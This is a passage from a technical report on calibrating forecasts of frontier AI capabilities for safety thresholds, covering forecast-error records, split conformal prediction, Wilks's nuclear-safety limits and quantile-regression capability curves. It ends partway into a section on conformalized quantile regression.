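*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A note from July revised the pace to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%. The scenario overestimated capability, so it was pessimistic in this report's terms.

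The 65% depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averages over individual predictions gave 75% (mean) and 84% (median). Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method, but the choice matters as much as several months of new data. The group's published graph of time horizons also contained a mistake. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model behind it. A calibration record should use the published curve despite the mistake, because a developer would have acted on it.

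The August regrading also left out older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. This is defensible for measuring the current pace, but it would not be acceptable in a calibration record, because the omitted predictions include at least one large miss, the SWE-bench score.

Todd points out that *AI 2027* described its authors' single most likely course of events, not a median. The most likely date can be well before the median when long delays are possible, so some of the gap is to be expected. A record of past errors should keep the two kinds of forecast separate.

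The scenario doesn't seem to overestimate AI in every respect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance.

### Forecasts of hazardous capabilities

Forecasts of dangerous abilities matter most for safeguards, and there are far fewer of them. The largest underestimate in the table above was for Cybench, a test of hacking. Some forecasters thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on it, and others seem not to have extrapolated the existing trend at all. The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high in 2025, which it did. One outcome with a 30%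 forecast is not surprising by itself, but Epoch AI found that many forecasters had specifically doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Most forecasts were therefore more than five years too late, which is the dangerous direction. The median expert linked this capability to a rise in the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

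In a laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the randomised trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with internet access only and some with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

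The median forecasts imply a value of about 2.3 for the uplift ratio from the previous section, while the trial found about 0.8. The same kinds of expert thus underestimated how well AI would answer virology questions but overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. So a developer with a threshold for real-world uplift can't use benchmark forecasts to estimate the bias in its own forecasts. The trial used models from mid-2025, though, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

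### Measuring the bias

In an older tournament, held in 2022, forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions with known answers. On three AI benchmarks and an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. But superforecasters expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, when the actual figure was 0.01 million. Underestimating progress seems to be particular to AI in recent years, which is a reason to measure the bias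 using AI forecasts only.

A developer can summarise the bias with the median signed error and the share of errors that are positive. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark errors are positive. This is weak evidence of bias, because if positive and negative errors were equally likely and independent, four or more of the five would be positive 19% of the time. With nineteen errors and the same assumptions, at least fourteen would have to be positive for the probability of getting that many or more to fall below 5%.

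Real forecast errors are rarely independent. The survey has 421 forecasters, but its median forecasts give only five benchmark errors, and one strong new model can raise scores on several of those benchmarks at once. Todd's examples, the mathematics survey and the 2022 tournament also overlap, because all three include the same surge in mathematical ability. Retrospectives are also not a random sample, since forecasters have more reason to write about surprising results.

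The evidence still suggests that most forecasters have underestimated AI performance on benchmarks since 2022. But the errors range from slight overestimates to misses of 60 points, depending on who was forecasting and what they were forecasting, so the evidence doesn't support a standard correction that every developer could apply.

A developer does not need to correct for bias separately, because the margin is a quantile of signed errors. If a forecaster is usually 8 points too low, the margin is already larger as a result. Adding 8 points to the forecast and then the same margin would count the bias twice. A developer who prefers to correct the forecast has to recalculate each past error, using only the correction it could have known when that forecast was made.

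### Making errors from old data

Few developers have nineteen real forecasts of the same kind. They can collect more errors by fitting a trend to early data, using it to predict the later data, and measuring how far off it was. The 2022 tournament offers some support for using a trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation, and even the group median did not clearly beat it, though many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Developers can also rerun a trend on old data, which they can't do with a panel of experts who already know what happened.

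Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use this approach for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small training runs and then used to predict the loss of larger ones. Theirs is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

Here E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The quantity h is the sum of three handicaps: too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting to a small data set. The formula predicted held-out results better than the best competing formula in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions led Bryant and Liu to ask how far off any single prediction could be.

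They first consider the bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty. An analyst draws many new data sets at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refits the formula to each. The spread of the predictions shows how much the fitted curve depends on which runs happened to be in the data. Like the first range for Czuber's counts, this interval is too narrow because it leaves out the scatter of new results. It also leaves out any error from using the wrong formula, since every refit uses the same one. More data keeps shrinking the interval but doesn't remove either source of error.

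In one of their comparisons, they fitted the Chinchilla formula, a widely used scaling law, to small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and then predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute. The typical error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, or roughly a third. Over 200 bootstrap refits, 95% of the values were between 0.328 and 0.334, so refitting barely changed this large error.

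Bryant and Liu therefore collect actual prediction errors, with a series of nested cut-offs. With 100 training runs, the procedure would go like this:

1. Sort the runs along the quantity to extrapolate, for example from least to most compute.
2. Make the first cut after run 40.
3. Fit the formula to runs 1 to 40 only.
4. Divide the other 60 runs into slices of ten.
5. Predict the loss of each run in all the slices.
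6. For each run, record the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss.
7. Move the cut up by five runs and repeat steps 3 to 6. The last cut comes after run 85.

A positive error here means the loss was lower than forecast, so the model was better than expected. This matches the sign convention for capability, where a positive error also means the forecast underestimated the model.

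To put a 90% band around a new prediction, Bryant and Liu leave 5% of the errors outside at each end. If the predicted loss is L̂ and the two cut-off errors are q₊ and q₋, the band runs from L̂ × e^(−q₊) to L̂ × e^(−q₋). With an invented prediction of 2.00 and cut-offs of +0.04 and −0.02, it runs from 1.92 to 2.04. The band extends further below the prediction than above it because the underestimates of ability were larger. A developer worried about capability needs only the lower end, 1.92, which has a nominal miss rate of 5%.

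### How much evidence the manufactured errors contain

The ten cuts in this example produce 375 errors, but from only 60 different runs. The procedure predicts each of the last 15 runs ten times, so they account for 40% of the errors, while runs 41 to 45 appear only once each. By the ranking argument, 375 exchangeable errors would support a bound with 99.7% coverage, while 60 would support at most 98.4%.

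Even 60 overstates the number of separate tests of whether the trend holds, which is probably closer to a handful. All the errors from one cut come from the same fitted curve, so if that curve is too high at the high-compute end, most of its errors there will be positive. Neighbouring cuts also share most of their data.

The pooled errors also mix short forecasts with long ones. The first cut predicts run 100 from the first 40 runs, and the last cut predicts run 86 from the first 85. A developer who needs a margin for a particular forecast distance could keep only the errors from the matching slice, but would then have fewer errors to work with.

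Bryant and Liu note that conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and for that reason they choose past errors that lie along the direction of extrapolation. These errors are more relevant, but they still aren't exchangeable with the error on a run larger than any in the data, so the proved coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these bands. On seven large language-model runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, the predictions from Bryant and Liu's formula were close to the results and the bands were narrow. The Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss, which means it underestimated the models. Seven runs are too few to confirm a 90% band, because a band with a true coverage of only 80% would contain all seven about one time in five.

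For a capability forecast, a developer would sort results by release date and make each cut at a date. METR's time-horizon trend begins in 2019, so it has room for only about six non-overlapping twelve-month forecasts, and nineteen would take nineteen years. Adding other benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the same models set the records on most of them.

Hindsight also usually makes manufactured errors too small. An analyst in 2026 knows which benchmarks turned out to matter and which kind of curve fits them, while a forecaster in 2023 had to guess. The analyst should choose the kind of curve before looking at the errors and use only scores that were public at each cut. The analyst should also label manufactured errors in the record and list the number of non-overlapping periods beside them. If the errors from real forecasts are clearly larger, the developer should base the margin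 on them, even if there are only a few.

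## Computing a margin from past errors

To compute the margin, a developer sorts the past errors in its calibration record from smallest to largest, counts up to a position that depends on the miss rate, and adds the error at that position to the new forecast. This procedure is called *split conformal prediction* because it keeps the data used to build the forecasting method separate from the data that supply the errors. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) notes that the two sets need not resemble each other. Real forecasts meet the split requirement because the forecaster made each one before its outcome existed.

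### The rule

Call the past errors E₁ to Eₙ and let α be the miss rate.

1. Sort the errors from the most negative to the most positive.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
3. Take the kth error in the sorted list as the margin. If k is larger than n, the list has no such error and the margin is infinite.
4. Add the margin to the new forecast to get the upper bound.

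The formula uses n + 1 because the next error, which is still unknown, also belongs in the list. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) states the same rule as adding one infinite value to the past errors and then taking the ordinary quantile of the longer list. The infinite value represents the unknown error in the worst case.

### The example record

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster has made nineteen forecasts of the frontier level, each for twelve months ahead. The unit is a doubling of capability, so an error of +1 means that capability turned out twice as high as forecast. In date order, the errors are:

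0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0.1, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 2.2, 1.6

The later errors are mostly larger than the earlier ones, which is a warning that they may not be exchangeable, but the calculations in this section treat them as if they were. Sorted, they become:

−0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2

The new forecast is that in twelve months the frontier level will be 3 doublings above today's, or 8 times as high. The capability threshold is 4.2 doublings above today's level, or about 18 times as high. Capability will therefore reach the threshold within the twelve months only if the forecast is too low by at least 1.2 doublings.

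| Coverage | Position k | Margin (doublings) | Upper bound (doublings above today) | Crossing ruled out within the year? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 | 1.1 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 90% | 18 | 1.6 | 4.6 | No |
| 95% | 19 | 2.2 | 5.2 | No |
| 99% | 20 | Infinite | Infinite | No |

The frontier level never falls, so an upper bound on its level in twelve months also holds for every month before then. A developer who accepts a 20% miss rate can treat a crossing this year as ruled out and wait, but one who accepts only 10% can't and should start on the safeguards now. Both have the same forecast and the same record of past errors, so the decision depends on the miss rate, which the developer should choose before seeing a table like this one.

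The developer can also work backwards from the threshold. Three of the nineteen errors are at least 1.2, the gap between the forecast and the threshold. Adding one for the unseen error gives 4 out of 20, or 20%, which is the lowest miss rate at which the bound stays below the threshold. Statisticians call this figure a conformal p-value. It shows how close the decision is, since tightening the miss rate from 20% to 15% would raise the margin to 1.3 and the bound to 4.3, just above the threshold. It isn't the probability that capability will cross the threshold this year.

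### Why the coverage holds

The proof extends the argument about late buses from the first section to any position in the list. Let Eₙ₊₁ be the next error.

1. The outcome exceeds the upper bound only if Eₙ₊₁ is larger than the margin, which is the kth smallest past error.
2. Put all n + 1 errors in order and let R be the position of Eₙ₊₁. If the errors are exchangeable, R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.
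3. If R is k or less, at most k − 1 past errors come before Eₙ₊₁. The kth smallest past error is then at least as large as Eₙ₊₁, and the bound holds.
4. The probability that R is k or less is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α.

In the example, the 90% margin is the 18th error, and the next error has an 18 in 20 chance of landing in one of the first 18 positions. Only step 2 assumes exchangeability.

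Two errors in the record are both 0.3, so step 2 needs a way to order them. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks ties at random, which keeps every position equally likely. A tie at the margin can only raise the coverage, by at most the number of extra tied errors divided by n + 1. The two tied errors here are in positions 8 and 9, too low to affect any margin a developer would use.

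If there are no ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), so rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the requested coverage. With nineteen errors, a developer who asks for 88% coverage gets 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that choosing randomly between two neighbouring positions can make the coverage match the requested level exactly. But few developers would want the decision to start building safeguards to depend on a random number, and rounding up is more cautious.

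Using a spreadsheet's standard percentile function is less cautious than using the rule, because the function usually interpolates between neighbouring values and makes no allowance for the unseen error. For the example record, it gives a 90th percentile of 1.36, which guarantees only 85% coverage. It gives a 99th percentile of 2.09, although the correct 99% margin is infinite and the forecaster has already made a larger error than 2.09.

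### Signed errors and one-sided bounds

The median error in the example record is +0.4, and the margin already includes that bias. If the forecaster had added 0.4 to every forecast, including the new one, every past error would be 0.4 lower and the 90% margin would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. The new forecast would rise from 3 to 3.4, so the upper bound would still be 4.6.

Many conformal methods use only the size of each error, not its sign, and extend the interval equally far on either side of the forecast. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines*, prove that a constant bias of b can lengthen such an interval by up to 2|b|, but leaves an interval built from signed errors unchanged. In the example record, a symmetric 90% interval around the original forecast runs from 1.4 to 4.6, a length of 3.2. After the correction of 0.4,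 it runs from 2.2 to 4.6, a length of 2.4. The bias had therefore added 0.8 doublings, the maximum for a bias of 0.4, all at the lower end.

Cheung and colleagues tested this on medical scans of 40 patients, using software that reconstructs images from a small number of X-rays. The software consistently overestimated the volume of the right lung, by about 87 cubic centimetres. For the lung, two-sided 90% intervals averaged 304 cubic centimetres when computed from the sizes of the errors and 200 when computed from signed errors. For the heart, where the bias was less than 2 cubic centimetres, signed errors gave longer intervals, averaging 450 cubic centimetres compared with 303.

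A developer who needs only an upper bound doesn't face this trade-off. A signed error is never larger than its absolute value, so at the same miss rate the one-sided margin (the kth signed error) is at most as large as the symmetric margin (the kth absolute error). It is smaller if the largest absolute errors came from overestimates of capability.

Two-sided intervals also make the margin larger than the accepted miss rate requires. A 90% interval built from signed errors usually allows a 5% miss rate at each end, as Bryant and Liu do when they predict a model's loss on data it has not seen. In the example, that interval runs from 2.4 to 5.2 doublings. Half of the accepted miss rate is reserved for capability below 2.4, which would need no extra safeguards. The developer therefore has to prepare for 5.2 doublings instead of the 4.6 given by a one-sided 90% bound, a level about 1.5 times as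 high. A developer who wants the protection of a bound at 5.2 should use it but call it a 95% upper bound.

A symmetric interval can also fail more often on the dangerous side than its overall coverage suggests. In tests with skewed errors, *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) found that standard intervals missed too many outcomes on the side with the long tail and too few on the other. Calibrating each side separately fixed the problem but made the intervals slightly wider. The long tail in those tests was on the low side, while in the example record it is on the high side, since the largest error is 1.8 above the median and the smallest is only 1.0 below it.

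In the same paper, a method that didn't allow negative corrections could not lower the upper bound far enough, and in one test the bound covered every outcome. Under the rule, a forecaster who nearly always overestimates capability would have a negative margin, putting the upper bound below the forecast. A developer may reasonably prefer to set such a margin to zero as a precaution, but the coverage will then be higher than the stated figure.

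### How many errors the rule needs

The margin is finite only if k is no larger than n. That requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer past errors, the method keeps its guarantee only by including every possible outcome, which makes the margin infinite. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats this case separately in its proof because an infinite bound holds trivially. A developer with an infinite margin can't use the record to rule out a crossing at that miss rate, whatever the forecast.

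| Coverage | Fewest errors for a finite margin | Fewest errors before the margin can ignore the largest one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

With the minimum number of past errors, the margin is the largest error in the record, so one unusual year can determine it. If the error of 2.2 had been 4.0, the 95% margin would also be 4.0, but the 90% margin would still be 1.6. If the developer had to void one entry because an evaluator had withdrawn a score, only eighteen errors would remain and the 95% margin would become infinite.

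These minimums are hard to meet with capability data. As the previous section explained, METR's time-horizon trend has room for only about six non-overlapping twelve-month forecasts. Six errors support coverage of at most 6/7, or about 86%. A developer can get more errors by using overlapping periods or several benchmarks, and the formula will then return a finite 95% margin whether or not the extra errors are exchangeable with the next one.

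### Coverage for one particular record

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over all the records the developer might have collected. The proof treats the past errors and the next one as equally unknown, but the past errors are already fixed when the developer computes a margin. If the record happens to contain few large errors, the margin will be too small and its true coverage will be below 90%, while a record with many large errors will give coverage above 90%.

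We can calculate how much the coverage varies if we assume that the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. For each error, consider the share of all possible errors that lie below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The true coverage of the 90% margin is the share for the 18th smallest error, so it varies like the 18th smallest of nineteen independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

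That number follows what statisticians call a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Hulsman proves the general result: with n errors and the margin at position k, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, or is higher if there are ties. The probability that the true coverage is below some value c is the probability that at least eighteen of the nineteen shares are below c:

19c¹⁸(1 − c) + c¹⁹

For the example record, this formula gives:

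- a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%
- an 8% chance that it is below 80%
- a 5% chance that it is below about 77%

The average is still 90%, because many records give more coverage than that. If the assumptions were true, a regulator overseeing many developers with separate records would find that about 90% of their bounds held. But each developer has only its own record and can't tell from it whether its margin gives less than 90% coverage.

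Coverage varies less with a longer record of errors. Its standard deviation is the square root of α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. For a 90% margin, increasing the record from nineteen errors to ninety-nine reduces the standard deviation from 6.5 percentage points to 3.0 and raises the 5th percentile of the coverage from 77% to about 85%.

The variation also affects a developer who keeps using the same margin. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the probability that a fixed margin will cover a given number of future outcomes, assuming only that all the errors are exchangeable and have no ties. If the developer uses the margin of 1.6 for its next ten forecasts, the chance of three or more misses is 10.5%. It would be 7.0% if the true miss rate were known to be exactly 10% and the misses were independent. The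 chance is higher with the fixed margin because, if the margin is too small, it is too small for all ten forecasts, so misses tend to occur together.

Coverage can also differ between circumstances. A margin might hold in 98% of ordinary years and only 58% of years with a major technical advance. If one year in five had such an advance, the margin would still have 90% coverage overall. A developer who knows a major advance is under way therefore can't rely on the overall figure. Hulsman notes that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a given coverage in every circumstance while keeping its bounds finite.

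### Wilks's limits and the nuclear precedent

A developer who isn't satisfied with average coverage can ask for a margin that is very likely to have enough coverage. Engineers faced this problem long before conformal prediction existed. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book published by Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the solution to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart, a founder of that field, wanted limits containing a stated share of a factory's output. In 1941, Samuel Wilks proved that values from a sorted sample could serve as such limits, whatever the shape of the distribution.

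Wilks's method uses two percentages. A "95/95" upper limit is one that, with 95% confidence, is above at least 95% of all possible values. Suppose an engineer takes the largest of N independent values as the limit. It fails only if all N values happen to fall within the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᴺ. The engineer needs this to be 5% or less:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

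The smallest sample is therefore 59, or 93 if the limit is the second-largest value. By the same calculation, a developer needs 59 trials with no successes, or 93 with one, to show that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below 5%.

Hulsman shows that split conformal prediction and Wilks's method are closely related. Both set the margin at one of the sorted past errors, and for a given position in the list, the same Beta distribution describes their coverage. They differ in which position they use. With 59 past errors, the conformal rule for 95% average coverage uses the 57th, which is the third-largest. Wilks's 95/95 limit uses the largest, which has an average coverage of 59/60, or 98.3%.

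Nuclear engineers use Wilks's method to show that a reactor would survive an accident such as the loss of its cooling water. US rules limit the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). In 1974, the rules prescribed deliberately pessimistic methods for calculating the cladding's temperature. Later research showed that these methods greatly overstated the temperature and restricted how some plants could operate. In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to allow realistic calculations if the operator also measured their uncertainty and showed a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

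The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the revised rule, accepts 95% as a high probability, mainly because this is consistent with standard engineering practice. The guide's basic approach doesn't require a separate confidence level. For example, if an operator can justify assuming a bell curve, it can set the limit two standard deviations above the average. This limit is higher than the 95th percentile, and the difference allows for uncertainty about the distribution.

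According to Mendizábal Sanz, the confidence level became standard after GRS, a German reactor-safety company, adopted Wilks's method. In this method, an analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the accident simulation 59 times and compares the highest temperature with the legal limit. Many other companies, including the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, followed GRS, and regulators began to require an explicit pair of percentages, usually 95/95. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation.

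The method tends to overestimate. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a bell curve whose true 95th percentile was 1.645. With 59 values, the estimate was 2.313, about 41% too high. They warn that such results may be overly conservative. Mendizábal Sanz considers this tendency an advantage for a regulator because it adds to the safety margin. For an AI developer, the value of the extra confidence depends on how burdensome the additional early starts are.

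The nuclear precedent shows that regulators will accept a distribution-free limit in a field where failures are catastrophic, but it gives less support for the assumptions behind a capability margin. A nuclear analyst draws the simulation's inputs at random, so the 59 results are independent, and can run it again if 59 aren't enough. Mendizábal Sanz stresses that the sample must be truly random. An AI developer can't draw past years at random or get more of them.

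Wilks's limit also covers only what the simulation produces, which may differ from what a reactor would do. The NRC therefore expects operators to compare their simulations with experiments. Most of these experiments take place in facilities much smaller than a power reactor, so operators also have to justify applying the results at full scale. A developer's past errors, by contrast, come from real outcomes, so they already include the forecasting method's mistakes. But the next model may be much larger than any in the record, and the developer has no experiment at that scale to check against.

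Nineteen errors are too few for a 95/95 margin or even a 90/95 margin, which needs 29. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, a developer can still calculate the minimum coverage of each margin with 95% confidence. For the example record, the margin of 1.1 doublings has 80% coverage on average and at least 64% with 95% confidence. For the margin of 1.6, the figures are 90% and 77%, and for 2.2 they are 95% and 85%. A developer that reports a margin to a regulator should give both figures and the number of errors used, because "90%" alone could be based on nineteen errors or a thousand.

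## Estimating a high quantile directly

The 90% margin from the example record is 1.6 doublings for every forecast. A forecaster who expects developers to refine existing models gets the same margin as one who expects them to scale up an untested training method, even though the untested method's results are much harder to predict.

Quantile regression avoids this by estimating the upper bound directly, as a curve over something the forecaster knows in advance, such as the compute a developer plans to use. The curve sits further above the typical result where past outcomes were widely scattered.

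### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

Ordinary regression runs a curve through the middle of the data by minimising squared errors. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, looks for a curve with a chosen share τ of the outcomes below it. It does this by minimising the *pinball loss*. For an outcome y and a curve value q, the loss is:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the curve
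- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

With τ at 0.9, an outcome one unit above the curve costs 0.9, and an outcome one unit below it costs only 0.1.

To see why this produces a quantile, suppose the curve is a single number q, and raise it by a tiny amount d. Each outcome above q is now closer, which lowers its loss by τd. Each outcome below q is further away, which raises its loss by (1 − τ)d. If F is the share of outcomes below q, the average loss changes by

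d × [F(1 − τ) − (1 − F)τ] = d × (F − τ)

Raising q therefore lowers the loss while F is less than τ and increases it once F is greater. The loss is lowest when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, which makes q the τ quantile.

For the nineteen errors in the example record, with τ at 0.9, the total losses are:

| Candidate margin (doublings) | Loss from errors above it | Loss from errors below it | Total |
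| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 (the median) | 5.49 | 0.41 | 5.90 |
| 1.3 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 2.71 |
| 1.6 | 0.54 | 2.14 | 2.68 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

The minimum is at 1.6, which is also the 90% conformal margin. At 99%, minimizing the pinball loss gives 2.2, the largest error in the record, while the conformal rule gives an infinite margin. The results differ because the pinball loss describes only the errors already in the record and doesn't account for the next one.

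A fitted quantile curve also tends to cover slightly fewer outcomes than intended. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2021 paper, proves this for linear quantile regression, even when the true relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give one reason: outcomes become rarer further into the tail, so setting a bound too low loses more coverage than setting it too high by the same amount gains. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed and the estimated 90% quantile is equally likely to be 0.3 standard deviations too low or too high. The low estimate covers 83.7% of outcomes and the high one 94.3%, for an average of 89%.

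*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) notes that overcoverage can also occur, but undercoverage is more common. One existing correction adjusts the target level to account for overfitting, but its derivation assumes the same simple linear model.

### A quantile curve for AI capabilities

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used quantile regression to estimate how high a model could score on AI benchmarks given the compute used to train its base model. A base model is the model before developers adapt it for tasks such as following instructions. Many developers adapt the same base model in different ways, so scores vary widely at the same level of compute.

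Their data came mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested roughly 2,400 more models themselves. The six benchmarks cover following instructions (IFEval), hard mathematics (MATH Lvl 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR), logic and language puzzles (BBH) and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro). For each benchmark, they fitted the 98% quantile as an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

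q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. Together, a and β set where and how steeply the curve rises, and β can't be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows. With τ at 0.98, the fit weights a model's distance above the curve 49 times as heavily as the same distance below it. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training compute, the fitted 98% quantile was a score of 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Lvl 5 and 42% on GPQA.

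Zhang and colleagues chose a high quantile over the maximum because the best score in a group tends to rise with the number of models in it, even if the models are no better. A single outlier can also set the maximum. For example, a model named "Benchmaxx", built on Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

To test the curves, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, and then each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and checked it on the next. The calibration error is the gap between the share of models that fell below the curve and the intended 98%. These are the averages over the six benchmarks and three pairs of periods:

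| Type of curve | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The sigmoid did best on later models, so compute helps to predict how high scores can go. But its average coverage error of 2.2 points is large for a curve that only 2% of models should exceed. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a curve can overcover by at most 2 points. In at least some cases, therefore, more than 4% of models exceeded the curve, over twice the intended share.

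On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target in every period. Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe these curves as stable, but a developer using one as a safety bound should plan for a miss rate of up to 4%. The curves undercovered on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, most clearly in the earliest pair of periods. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated 98% quantile on MATH Lvl 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

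### Drift over time and extrapolation in scale

These tests checked each curve only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. They therefore show whether a curve fitted in one quarter still holds in the next. They provide much less evidence about whether it holds for a model larger than any in the data, which is what a developer planning its largest training run needs to know.

The largest errors were in a few of the middle and upper ranges of compute. When Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, released up to March 2026, the old curves still lay above nearly all of the best scores, with MATH Lvl 5 as the main exception. The MATH Lvl 5 curve had risen mostly at the high-compute end, where a developer of frontier models would use it.

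The data may also contain less information than one would expect from the number of models. In the first period, 436 models came from base models that developers had used at least ten times, and 299 of these came from Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. Models with the same base have the same training compute, so these 299 scores give information about only two points on the curve.

This curve also doesn't match the frontier level, which is the best score of any model. The curve allows one model in fifty to exceed it. If developers release 100 models and each has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the curve, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The curve therefore suits a developer asking about one planned model better than a regulator asking about all of them.

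A regulator would also struggle to find the data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for compute estimates for 27 closed systems, whose weights are not public, and found none for 19, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems in the audit had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon, far too few to locate a 98% quantile. A developer knows its own training compute, so it could fit such a curve to its own models, but it has fewer models than a leaderboard lists.

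Even when compute is known, it doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models' scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose clearly with compute, but their scores on two mathematics tests did not.

If an entirely new training method moved the curve upwards, the developer would see undercoverage in the next period and then refit the curve, which is one period too late for a safety margin. Frequent refitting would at least be affordable. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing which models to test recovered nearly the same curves for about 20% of the full testing cost.

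### Correcting the curve with held-out errors

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, repair the coverage of a quantile curve by adding a conformal step. For an upper bound with miss rate α, the procedure is:

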